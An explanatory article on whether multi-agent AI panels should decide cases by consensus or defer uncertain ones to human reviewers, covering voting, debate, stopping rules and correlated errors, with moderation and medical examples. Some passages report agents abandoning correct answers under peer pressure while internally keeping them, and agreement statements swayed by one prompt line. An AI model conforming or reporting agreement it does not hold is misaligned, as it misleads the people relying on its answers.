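# Sending Uncertain Cases to Humans or Seeking Consensus in Multi-Agent AI Systems

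## Two ways to use several AI agents on one decision

Some AI systems give the same case to several AI models, or to several copies of one model with different instructions, and collect an answer from each. The case may be a medical question, an insurance claim or a reported social media post. The answers often agree, but the system needs a rule for when they don't. A consensus design always turns the answers into one output, by a vote, a debate among the agents or another procedure. A deferral design settles some cases itself and sends the rest to a person.

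Content moderation, or deciding which posts a platform takes down, produces many cases where answers differ. *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, a 2026 workshop poster by Wawer and Chudziak, describes one. Five agents, each with its own brief, judged a post whose author complained that "these people" had "completely lost touch with reality" and were wrecking all that the author's own side had built. The harm-prevention agent voted to remove it because the words dehumanise a group and present it as a threat to everything. The community-norms agent also voted to remove it, because vague talk of "these people" plus catastrophe matched the platform's norms on hostile rhetoric. The other three voted to keep it. The free-expression agent saw an opinion about an unnamed group, with no threat in it. The legal agent found that the post targets no protected class and falls short of the American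 test for incitement. The context agent found no slur, read the post as a political grievance, and noted that the answer depended on context.

In that run, the agents voted three to two to keep the post. If the post had been a reply in a thread about a refugee hostel, and the context agent could read the thread, that agent could easily have voted to remove it. The vote would then have been three to two for removal.

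A consensus design with a majority rule removes the post on that 3–2 vote. The author gets a notice within seconds, and the two arguments for keeping the post end up in a log, if anywhere. A deferral design might act alone only when at least four of the five agents agree, so here it escalates the post, meaning that it sends the post to a human reviewer for a decision. The reviewer sees the sentence, the thread and the reasons on both sides, and may well remove the post too. The context agent's change of vote switched the majority-rule outcome from keeping the post to removing it, but it makes no difference under the deferral rule, which sends a 3–2 vote to the reviewer whichever side has the three.

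### Agreement, confidence and coverage

An agent is a model plus its instructions and tools, and a panel is the set of agents that judge the same case. The vote share is the fraction of the panel that gives the most common answer, here 3/5 or 0.6. With five agents and two possible answers, the vote share can't go below 0.6, so a share of 0.6 means the panel is as divided as it can be, not that it is "60% sure".

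A confidence score is calibrated when it matches how often the answer is right, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Agreement between answers is often poorly calibrated. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from language models, 50 per question. Some of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. When at least 80% of the answers from GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, agreed on one of these problems, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. An exploratory check on newer Claude models suggested the same pattern. Agreement gave some information about correctness in every setting Ding tested, but not enough to be treated as the probability that an answer is right.

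Those answers came from one model at a time. Asking one model the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer is called self-consistency, which differs from polling a panel of different models. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) explains how errors affect the two methods. A model with a misconception repeats it in most samples, so the wrong answer wins the majority. Models trained separately tend to make different mistakes, so their wrong answers scatter while the right one collects votes. In Liu's experiments, the mixed panel was more accurate and self-consistency was better calibrated, though only in relative terms, as the 48% shows. The moderation panel above fits neither description. All its agents ran on one model, DeepSeek-V3, under five different prompts, so they may all share that model's blind spots.

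Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides without a person. A consensus design has 100% coverage by definition. A deferral design has lower coverage but can make fewer errors on the cases it decides. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026), three agents, all using the model Qwen3-32B, answered questions from the US medical licensing exam. The system's error rate was about 16.7% when it answered every question, and 10.2% on the 80% of answers with the most agreement among the agents' first, independent votes.

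At those rates, out of 1,000 questions, the system answers 800 without review and gets 82 of them wrong. The other 200 go to a clinician. The system would have gotten about 85 of these wrong, but the clinician also spends time on the remaining 115, which it had right.

### Where the two designs come from

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about majority votes between two options. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. For example, a majority of five voters who are each right 70% of the time is right about 84% of the time. The independence assumption is the weak point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that voters who never speak to each other still share evidence,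 language and methods, so they tend to be wrong together.

Machine-learning researchers call the same idea an ensemble, in which several models vote and the gain comes from the models making different errors. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a version for moderation in which one agent prosecutes a post, another defends it and a third gives the verdict. Although the agents argue first, this is a consensus design because the system always produces a verdict and no person takes part.

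The deferral design comes from pattern recognition. A machine that reads handwriting can reject a smudged character, and someone has to decide how readily it does so. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rule for rejection and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Rejection makes sense when it does less harm than an error. One example in *Learning with Rejection* is a telephone dialogue system that passes the caller to a customer representative.

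In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) divide such a system into a predictor, which produces an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to use it. The rejector may reject a case because it is ambiguous or because it is unlike anything in the training data. Counting votes is a natural way to catch ambiguous cases but a less obvious way to catch novel ones, since agents with similar training may all make the same confident guess. The rejector can also be a trained model. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a separate model estimates how likely a moderation agent is to be wrong, and this estimate is used to divide the work between agents and human reviewers.

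Xu, Krzyżak and Suen brought the two approaches together as early as 1992, when they combined several classifiers to read handwritten numerals from US zip codes. At one setting, the combination read 98.9% correctly, got 0.90% wrong and rejected 0.2%. At a stricter setting, it read 95% correctly, got none wrong and rejected 5%, so avoiding nine errors per thousand numerals meant rejecting 48 more.

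### Settling some disagreements by machine

Any deferral design that uses a panel also needs a consensus rule for the cases it doesn't escalate. Liu describes the simplest mixture, which accepts a unanimous answer and escalates a split vote. Five agents answering a yes-or-no question allow few other mixtures. The threshold is the majority vote share below which a case goes to a person. At 0.6 no case is escalated, because the majority always has at least three of the five votes, so the system is a pure consensus design. At 0.8 the 3–2 splits go to a reviewer, and at 1.0 the 4–1 splits do too.

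Accepting every unanimous answer is risky. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that between 13% and 22% of unanimous answers on three medical benchmarks were wrong. Escalating every split, on the other hand, can send too many cases to humans. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) ran five moderation agents on 1,000 posts and counted fewer than four matching votes as disagreement. The agents disagreed on 762 posts, so escalating every split would have left less than a quarter for the system to decide. The posts were a stratified sample from a hate-speech collection, and an ordinary day's posts would probably include far more easy ones.

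The vote share alone isn't enough to decide which disagreements a machine should settle. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) propose default rules that other facts about the case can override. A post that carries high risk or a legal requirement goes to a person even if all the agents agree. A low-risk post can stay with the machine despite a split if reviewers are scarce. These rules are sensible, but the experiment tested only whether splits among the agents correspond to splits among people, not whether the rules improve moderation.

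### Three kinds of case

Disagreement means different things depending on the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three examples: logicians voting on whether an argument is valid, climate experts predicting the average temperature in 2100, and a parliament deciding whether to give the health system more money.

Some questions have checkable answers, such as whether an argument is valid or whether a program passes its tests. If agents disagree about one of these, at least one of them is wrong, and the easiest remedy is often to check. For the program, running the tests is better than holding another vote or asking a reviewer's opinion.

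When a question is about the future, such as what the temperature will be in 2100 or whether a borrower will repay a loan, the reviewer can't know the answer yet either. Escalating such a case helps only if the reviewer predicts better than the panel. The operator can check this by comparing their predictions with the outcomes as they arrive, but the record will be incomplete, because if a loan is refused, nobody learns whether the borrower would have repaid it.

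The parliament's decision depends on values, and so does much of the argument over the post about "these people". No later event will show that removing the post was correct. Condorcet's theorem applies only if a correct answer exists independently of the vote, and philosophers dispute whether moral questions have one. A standard that a society has settled beforehand could also supply the correct answer, and a platform's written policy is something like that. Some apparent conflicts of values come from badly worded instructions. Agents that disagree about "Is this post harmful?" may agree on the narrower question "Does this post attack a protected group?"

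Wawer and Chudziak argue that pushing agents to agree is reasonable when disagreement signals noise or faulty reasoning, but that on value-laden questions it may hide a real conflict. They have some evidence that the agents' disagreements are more than noise. In their poster, which used 600 posts, people's disagreement about a post averaged about 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the agents disagreed, and about 0.40 when they agreed. But people can also disagree because a post lacks context or because someone rated it carelessly, so the figures can't show that values were the cause.

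There is an argument for letting an AI panel decide even when the public is divided over a post. One human reviewer only adds another opinion, and two reviewers may treat identical posts differently. A fixed panel with fixed instructions should be more even-handed. However, a human reviewer can explain the decision and reconsider it.

### Errors, time, delay and who answers

Comparing the designs comes down to errors, human time, delay, and who answers for the decision. A system can do well on some of these and badly on others. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is a current example, although its change is from people to AI in general and doesn't test panels specifically. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI did half of the company's content review by June 2026. By November, Meta was reporting that its newer systems made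 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations. These are good results on errors and human time. But Harrison Dupré (2026), drawing on the *Guardian*'s reporting, writes in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees described systems that miss nuance, particularly outside English, and users who struggle to reach anyone able to fix a mistake. Both accounts can be true, because average performance can improve while the hard cases get worse.

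Each of these quantities is somewhat hard to measure. Errors include removing harmless posts and leaving harmful ones up, and the two are rarely equally harmful. When the right decision depends on values, someone has to define what counts as an error before anyone can count them. Human time includes appeals, so a consensus design that never escalates cases still uses people, but later and with users who are already angry. Deferral adds delay, but a post is either visible or hidden while it waits, so the system has already made a provisional decision about it.

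When five prompts decide a case by a 3–2 vote, only the operator who wrote the prompts and chose the voting rule is accountable for the decision. Escalating the case makes a named reviewer accountable too, though a reviewer with ten seconds per post may do little more than sign off. Outside guidance is still being prepared. In October 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, announced research into how platforms can moderate with language models and still respect free expression and human rights standards (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026).

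## Combining the agents' answers into one

The simplest way to combine the agents' answers is to give each agent one vote and choose the answer with the most votes. With two possible answers and an odd number of agents, a tie can't happen, but a third option makes ties possible. Suppose the platform can also keep a post but put a warning label on it, and the five moderation agents split two for removal, two for keeping and one for the label. Removal and keeping are tied, so the system needs another rule.

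One remedy is to have each agent rank the options. Suppose two agents most want to keep a post, two most want to remove it, and all four rank labeling it second. A fifth agent ranks labeling first, keeping second and removal third. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, labeling gets six points, keeping gets five and removal gets four. Labeling wins, although it was only one agent's first choice. That may be a decent compromise for a post, but on a question with one right answer, being the middle option doesn't make an answer more likely to be correct.

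*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared simple and ranked voting with cumulative voting, in which an agent spreads up to 25 points over the answers, and approval voting, in which it backs as many answers as it likes. Three copies of Llama 3 8B, each with a different expert role, talked for three rounds and then voted. After a tie, they talked for another round and voted again. If they were still tied at the round limit, the system took the first agent's answer, which is close to picking at random. On a general-knowledge test, simple voting almost never needed an extra round. Approval voting was still undecided at the limit in 59% of cases, because the agents tended to approve everything.

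### When a majority beats its members

Condorcet's theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that the voters' errors are independent. If three such agents are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But if each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one agent. And if each is right 80% of the time but all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is also right 80% of the time, so the second and third agents add to the cost without improving accuracy.

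*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a formula for how reliable a majority vote is. If N independent agents are each right with probability p above one half, the majority is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²). When p = 0.7, this lower bound is only 33% for five agents, while the true probability is 84%. For 101 agents with the same p, the bound puts the chance of a wrong majority below one in 3,000.

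They also prove a version for more than two answers, in which the right answer only has to be the one an agent is most likely to pick, even if that chance is below half. Suppose a question has four options, and each agent picks the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. Three such agents, with ties broken at random, get it right 44.8% of the time. The gain is small, and the tie rule matters a lot because all three agents give different answers in about a third of cases. The formal guarantee applies to this example only with more than 100 agents.

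Real panels are much less accurate than panels of independent agents would be, mainly because their agents' errors overlap. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B on whether 1,189 events had happened, giving all three the same search results. The best model alone was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4% of the time. A majority vote of three independent agents, each as accurate as the best model, would have been right about 92% of the time.

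### Letting the agents read each other's answers

In a debate, each agent first answers alone. It then reads the other agents' answers and reasons, and may revise its own answer. After a fixed number of rounds, a vote decides the final answer, so the tie rules for votes apply too.

Choi and colleagues measured what debate adds by comparing it with a vote on the agents' first answers. They ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on seven tests ranging from arithmetic to medicine. A single agent averaged 0.721, the best of nine debate settings averaged 0.738, and the vote averaged 0.769.

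The averages overstate voting's advantage, which came entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 0.99 and that debate setting 0.76. Over the other six tests, debate averaged 0.734 and voting 0.732. With a second model, Llama3.1-8B, voting stayed about two points ahead even with arithmetic excluded. The safe conclusion is that debate required much more computation without reliably improving on the vote.

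Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of how an agent reacts to a peer's vote. They represent the agent's belief by a Dirichlet distribution, which for two answers comes down to a pair of counts. An agent with the belief (6, 4) gives the right answer with probability 6/10. When it reads a vote, it adds one to the matching count. Now let one peer vote, and let that peer hold the same belief:

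- With probability 0.6 the peer votes for the right answer. The counts become (7, 4) and the belief rises to 7/11, or 0.636.
- With probability 0.4 the peer votes for the wrong answer. The counts become (6, 5) and the belief falls to 6/11, or 0.545.

The expected belief afterwards is 0.6 × 0.636 + 0.4 × 0.545 = 0.6, the same as before. This makes the belief a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value. Any particular debate still changes the agent's belief. If the votes keep coming from the current belief, about a quarter of long debates that start at (6, 4) settle on the wrong side of one half, but the average across all debates stays at 0.6.

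Debate that leaves the agents' average accuracy unchanged hurts the final vote, because it also makes the agents less independent. One Qwen2.5-7B agent was right on about 81% of the arithmetic problems. A majority vote of five independent agents with that accuracy would be right about 95% of the time. If the five talked until they all agreed, the vote would be right only about 81% of the time, because it would always match any one agent's answer. The measured accuracies of 0.99 and 0.76 roughly fit this pattern.

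The martingale result assumes that, on average, the peers whose answers an agent reads believe in the right answer as strongly as the agent does. Identical agents that all see each other's answers meet this condition, but an agent with a better-informed peer does not. If the peer's belief in the right answer were 0.8, the agent's expected belief would rise from 0.6 to 0.618, and if it were 0.4, the agent's would fall to 0.582. The model also has the agent count votes without weighing reasons, even though the case for debate is that a good argument should outweigh a bad one.

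Choi and colleagues tried to steer debate towards correct answers. When they had any agent that reached the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate, average accuracy rose to about 0.83. No real system can do this, because it would have to know the right answer already. A usable version, in which agents sometimes copied the previous round's majority, raised the average for two-round debate from 0.733 to 0.763, still slightly below a plain vote without debate.

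### Talking until enough agents agree

Researchers often use "consensus" narrowly, for rules that keep the agents talking until enough of them agree. Each agent in turn says whether it agrees with the current answer. A majority rule stops the discussion when more than 50% agree, a supermajority rule when more than 66% agree, and a unanimity rule when everyone does. With three agents, the majority and supermajority rules are equivalent, because two agreeing agents satisfy both. In the experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues, these two rules each ended about 80% of general-knowledge discussions in the first round, compared with 60% for unanimity.

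Such a rule can deadlock, particularly if it requires unanimity. Kaesberg and colleagues cut off every discussion after five rounds. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) requires unanimity at first but accepts a supermajority at the turn limit. Three agents answering a yes-or-no question can't deadlock under this rule, because at least two always give the same answer.

*L-MAD* tested the rule on questions about the Japanese Civil Code. The agents read an article and a statement, and decided whether the article supports it. In the design used for comparison, the agents talked for three rounds and then held a ranked vote. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over three years of questions.

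| Model | One agent, plain prompt | Three samples, majority vote | Debate, then ranked vote | Debate until consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 83.0 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 80.7 | 84.8 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 88.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 71.9 | 73.1 | 68.5 | 64.5 |

*L-MAD* concludes that consensus suits capable models, which can find the flaw in another agent's argument, and that voting keeps weaker models from agreeing too easily. The weakest model, Llama3.1-8B, did better alone than in either kind of debate, and the strongest, Qwen3-32B, did not improve with debate.

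The results of *L-MAD* are only weak evidence against Choi and colleagues. Debate beat the majority vote by several points with two of the models, but the vote used only three samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.1, a setting that makes a model give almost the same answer every time. For two of the four models, the voted average matched that of a single-agent legal-reasoning prompt to two decimal places. The test was also small, at 264 questions, so the 3.7-point lead for consensus with Qwen3-30B-A3B comes to about ten questions. The results do show that debate can beat one agent on legal questions, but they provide little evidence about whether it beats a stronger vote.

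The transcripts are more informative than the averages. Under one legal article, a person with restricted legal capacity can't cancel an act performed as someone's agent, except when acting as legal agent for another such person. A single AI agent read the main clause, missed the exception and got the question wrong in all three runs. The panel found the exception on its first turn. In another case, all three AI agents initially gave the correct answer, that a creditor holding property as security bears its management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. In the second round, one agent objected that the article contains no "unless" clause. The other two gave way, and the panel got the question wrong.

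Kaesberg and colleagues found that the best rule depends on the type of question. With Llama 3 8B, voting beat consensus by 13.2 points on reasoning tasks, and consensus beat voting by 2.8 points on knowledge tasks. Two thirds of the reasoning gap comes from one set of murder mysteries, where the 8B model failed to follow the instructions under the consensus rules. The 70B version did follow them, and consensus then scored about a point higher than voting. With the 70B model, the gap on knowledge tasks shrank to 0.7 points, and a single agent reasoning step by step beat both voting and consensus on those tasks. Voting kept a large lead only in reading comprehension, though in the 8B experiments consensus was better at recognising that a passage didn't contain the answer.

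Their more useful finding is that agents were more accurate when they worked more independently. Having every agent write its own draft before reading the others' raised accuracy by 3.3 points on a set of multi-step questions. Removing conversation and showing agents only each other's solutions from the previous round raised it by 7.4 points.

### When to stop

Both *L-MAD* and Kaesberg and colleagues found that accuracy tends to rise slightly as the panel gets larger and to fall as the discussion gets longer, so a good stopping rule is valuable. Stopping at the first agreement would have kept the correct answer about management costs. But first agreements can be wrong, and the next round sometimes corrects them.

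Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, give the example of three agents working on a maths problem. In one round they answer 17, 17 and 13. After reading each other's working, they answer 13, 17 and 13 in the next round. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17, which is wrong.

The rule sets how many agents must give the same answer and how many consecutive rounds their agreement must last. On grade-school maths problems with three models, stopping as soon as two agents agreed gave 85% accuracy, and requiring the agreement to last two rounds gave about 98%. Requiring three or four rounds took longer without improving accuracy. On much harder olympiad problems with five models, requiring three matching answers gave about 43% accuracy. Requiring four or five gave about the same accuracy, and waiting for all five to agree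 took longer.

The rule also saves time because the system can cancel the slowest agents once enough of the others have agreed. With GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the average time for a grade-school problem fell from 49 seconds to 8. Across four maths and knowledge tests, accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of a debate that waited for every agent.

Ruan and colleagues also prove that the quality of the answer never falls from one round to the next, assuming that an agent that reads a set of answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them. They tested this by pairing a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed its answers. Llama's score on a general-knowledge test rose from 43% to 79%, which is odd because DeepSeek-R1 scored only 63%. The assumption failed in the management-costs debate, where three right answers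 turned into three wrong ones. The stopping rule is sensible, but the guarantee depends on how well the agents judge each other's arguments. A mistake shared by all the agents will also pass any test of stability.

### Agents that go along with the majority

Agents in a debate often judge each other's answers poorly. In Kota's experiment with prediction-market questions, letting three models debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, below what any of them scored alone. Kota blames agents that were confident but wrong and talked others out of correct answers.

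Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 debates and studied 3,211 that ended in a wrong answer. Premature agreement appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. An agent that was right at the start but in the minority failed to change the outcome in 13.5% of debates and won the group over in 5.8%. On ethics questions the figures were 28.8% and 1.9%, which suggests that debate may not give a lone dissenter on a moderation panel a fair hearing. Enlarging the panel from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures.

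The same data also show a benefit from debate. A wrong initial majority turned into a right answer in 20.7% of debates, while a right majority turned wrong in only 3.6%. On medical questions, where the discussions relied more on evidence, 56% of debates recovered from a wrong majority. On ethics questions, debate did more harm than good, with 3.3% recovering and 12.3% going wrong. Pitre and colleagues also found that giving agents a way to look up evidence cut the failure rate on multi-step factual questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, a far larger improvement than they got from rearranging the team.

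An agent that joins the majority may not have changed its mind. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activations of four models on questions that require an intermediate fact. Agents that gave up their own answer under pressure from unanimous peers still represented the fact behind it. A count of agreeing agents therefore mixes agents that were persuaded with agents that merely went along. Small details of the set-up can also greatly change how often agents give in. Hiding an agent's own earlier answer from it raised the rate from 8% to 89% for one small model, Qwen3.5-4B.

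Statements of agreement are just as easy to manipulate. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran debates on political and social questions among recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6. Agents told to seek common ground reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the mix of models, compared with 10% to 19% when they were told to stress-test each other's positions. Yet in every mix, more than 92% of final choices matched the agent's first one. One line in the prompt could therefore end a discussion early or prolong it if the consensus rule relies on agents saying "I agree". Because these were opinion questions, the experiment can't show whether the agents were right to keep their original choices.

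### Do the results hold for newer models?

Most of the accuracy figures above come from models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026. One reason is that the strongest models get nearly everything right on the usual tests, which leaves little for debate to improve. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) gives this as a reason for using 23 smaller open models.

Their comparison is the fairest of these because it holds the number of generated answers equal. Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so they compared debate with a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. On four tests, a single agent averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that models read and write, mostly because the agents kept rereading each other's answers. Teams of different models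 did no better, and scored about one point below a vote among the same models. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange of answers.

Ferreira and colleagues also found that long debates can exceed the amount of text a model's server accepts, and that the excess disappears without an error message. When they fixed this in their own experiment, debate went from 1.8 points behind to a tie. Earlier experiments that didn't check for this problem may have made debate look worse than it is.

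The few tests on newer models suggest that the gains from voting shrink as well, at least when all the votes come from one model. Voting has no effect when the model gives the same answer every time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) took the majority answer from three calls to the same model on 30 questions about contracts. Accuracy rose by 0.41 points for Claude Sonnet 5, by 0.09 for GPT-5.6 Terra and not at all for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the vote corrected about 2% of answers and made about as many correct answers wrong.

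Models that reason at length before answering also seem harder to sway. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B changed 2% to 6% of its answers during debate, while ordinary models of similar size changed 42% to 90%. On one set of hard questions, debate raised the reasoning model's score from 86% to 90%. A single agent scored 85%, and debate used nearly 15 times as many tokens.

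*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that, for the same computing budget, a mixture of agents consistently beat both debate among equals and repeated voting. In a mixture of agents, each later layer of models writes new answers from the previous layer's outputs, with no memory of earlier rounds. Debate can also inform a separate judge model, which reads the arguments and decides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), GPT-5.2's score as judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the arguments, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. That one gain suggests that some newer models can use arguments well as judges, which is a different task from debating as equals on a panel.

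For a new consensus design, a vote on independent answers from different models is a sensible starting point, and debate should be added only if it improves results on the operator's own cases. A single exchange is worth trying, particularly if the agents can look things up. Debate may help on some cases even when its average gain is near zero. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate's many wins and losses against voting nearly cancelled out. Debating only the cases that it would fix would improve results considerably if those cases could be identified beforehand.

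### What one output gives and what it discards

Combining the agents' answers into one is fast. With the stopping rule of Ruan and colleagues, three commercial models settled a general-knowledge question in 14 seconds on average and an olympiad problem in just over three minutes. Cases don't wait for a reviewer, and a sudden increase in reports requires more computing rather than more staff. The same agents also handle every case, with the same instructions and counting rule.

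That uniformity is only partial, because the agents' answers vary from run to run. When *L-MAD* ran its Qwen3-32B panel three times with ranked voting, accuracy on one year's 109 questions had a standard deviation of nearly five points, so the panel must have answered some questions differently on different runs.

Combining the agents' answers into one hides how divided they were. In *L-MAD*, unanimous votes by mid-sized models were right about 70% of the time and split votes 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. About a quarter of the questions produced a split. A person who receives only "yes" can't tell whether the vote was unanimous or split. Voting at least leaves the split in the system's records, whereas a consensus rule pushes the agents to agree before anyone counts their answers.

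The minority's reasons disappear too. If the moderation panel removes the post about "these people", the author would want to raise the free-expression agent's point on appeal, that the post threatens nobody. In other tasks, the minority may have found something everyone else missed. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had panels of models look for errors in written reasoning. With a strong panel that included GPT-5.4, pooling every error any model reported caught more real errors than asking the models to agree on a list, but with three copies of a weaker model, discussion did better than pooling. An operator who wants one output can still save each agent's first answer and reasons before discussion starts. This requires only extra storage, because the agents have already produced them.

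## Choosing the agents and checking whether they share errors

Saving each agent's first answer lets an operator see later where the agents disagreed, but it doesn't reveal the cases where they all made the same mistake. Both consensus and deferral designs let such mistakes through. Suppose a post contains a new coded slur that none of the five moderation agents recognises, so all five vote to keep it. A consensus design keeps the post, and so does a deferral design, because it only sends a post to a reviewer when the agents disagree. One mistaken agent does little harm in either design, because the others outvote it or the disagreement brings in a reviewer.

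The shared-error floor is the share of all cases on which the whole panel gives the same wrong answer. Raising the agreement threshold can't remove these errors, because even a system that accepts only unanimous answers accepts them. A builder can lower the floor only by choosing agents that make fewer mistakes or whose mistakes differ from each other's.

### Calculating the shared-error floor

Liu calculates the floor from three numbers. The first is the agents' mean accuracy, a. The second is the error correlation, ρ, which is 0 when one agent's mistakes give no information about another's and 1 when the agents are always wrong on the same cases. The third is the shared-misconception rate, s, which is the chance that a mistaken agent gives the same wrong answer that other mistaken agents tend to give.

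Liu treats each case as having its own difficulty, meaning its own probability that an agent gets it right. These probabilities average a, and they spread out as ρ rises. At ρ = 0 all cases are equally hard. Near ρ = 1 almost every case is one that all the agents get right or all get wrong. For M agents, with k = 1/ρ − 1:

Floor = s^M × (1−a)k/k × ((1−a)k + 1)/(k + 1) × … × ((1−a)k + M − 1)/(k + M − 1)

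Take three agents with a = 0.8, ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.6. Then k = 1 and (1−a)k = 0.2.

- The first agent is wrong with probability 0.2/1 = 0.2.
- If the first is wrong, the second is wrong with probability 1.2/2 = 0.6.
- If both are wrong, the third is wrong with probability 2.2/3 = 0.733.
- All three are therefore wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.733 = 0.088.
- Three wrong agents all give the shared wrong answer with probability 0.6³ = 0.216.

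The floor is 0.088 × 0.216 = 0.019, or 19 cases in 1,000. If the errors were independent, the floor would be 0.2³ × 0.216 = 0.0017, or about two in 1,000.

Correlation also makes the panel look more reliable than it is. In this example the agents are unanimous on 69% of cases, compared with 51% if they were independent, so a design that escalates every split sends fewer cases to reviewers. But 2.8% of the unanimous answers are wrong, compared with 0.3% if the agents were independent.

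A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all mistaken agents give the same one and s = 1. This makes a large difference to a moderation panel choosing between "keep" and "remove". The table shows the floor for agents that are each right 80% of the time.

| Panel | Independent errors | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents, s = 0.6 | 0.17% | 1.9% |
| Five agents, s = 0.6 | 0.002% | 0.46% |
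| Three agents, yes-or-no question | 0.8% | 8.8% |
| Five agents, yes-or-no question | 0.03% | 5.9% |

Adding agents works well when agents that are wrong can give different wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, they all give the same wrong answer, and if their errors are also correlated, going from three agents to five lowers the error floor by only a third.

Liu's predictions of the floor were off by an average of 0.9 percentage points across seven sets of test questions. To get that accuracy, Liu had to replace s with separate rates for several popular wrong answers. With a single s, the formula predicted a floor of 41%, compared with a measured 14%, on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with up to ten options per question.

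The formula has a deeper weakness, because ρ describes agents two at a time, while the floor depends on all of them at once. For example, three agents might each answer the same four cases. If A is wrong on cases 1 and 2, B on 1 and 3, and C on 1 and 4, each pair shares one error. That is the overlap independence would give, so the error correlation is zero, yet all three agents are wrong on case 1. If C is instead wrong on cases 2 and 3, every pair still has a correlation of zero, but the three are never all wrong together.

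In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition maths problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, and it isn't a shared-error floor, because the models may have given different wrong answers. But it limits any vote, because a vote can't return a right answer that no agent gave. Chen also found that the gap between the actual and predicted rates grows with the number of models, so Liu's formula is probably safer for three or four agents than for twenty.

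### How reliable unanimous answers were

Liu's main panel had four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Across five tests, error correlation averaged 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models of different families. With a = 0.8, s = 0.6 and three agents, those correlations give floors of 2.7%, 2.0% and 1.8%. Most of the improvement comes from no longer polling the same model, and a different family adds a little more. (Repeated answers from one model probably have a higher s as well, which would widen the first gap.)

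The next table shows how often the four models were unanimous and how often they were then right.

| Questions | Panel's accuracy on all | Unanimous on | Right when unanimous | Shared-error floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
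| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

On MATH-500, a deferral design that accepts only unanimous answers would settle 425 of the 500 questions (85%) without a person, and two of those answers would be wrong.

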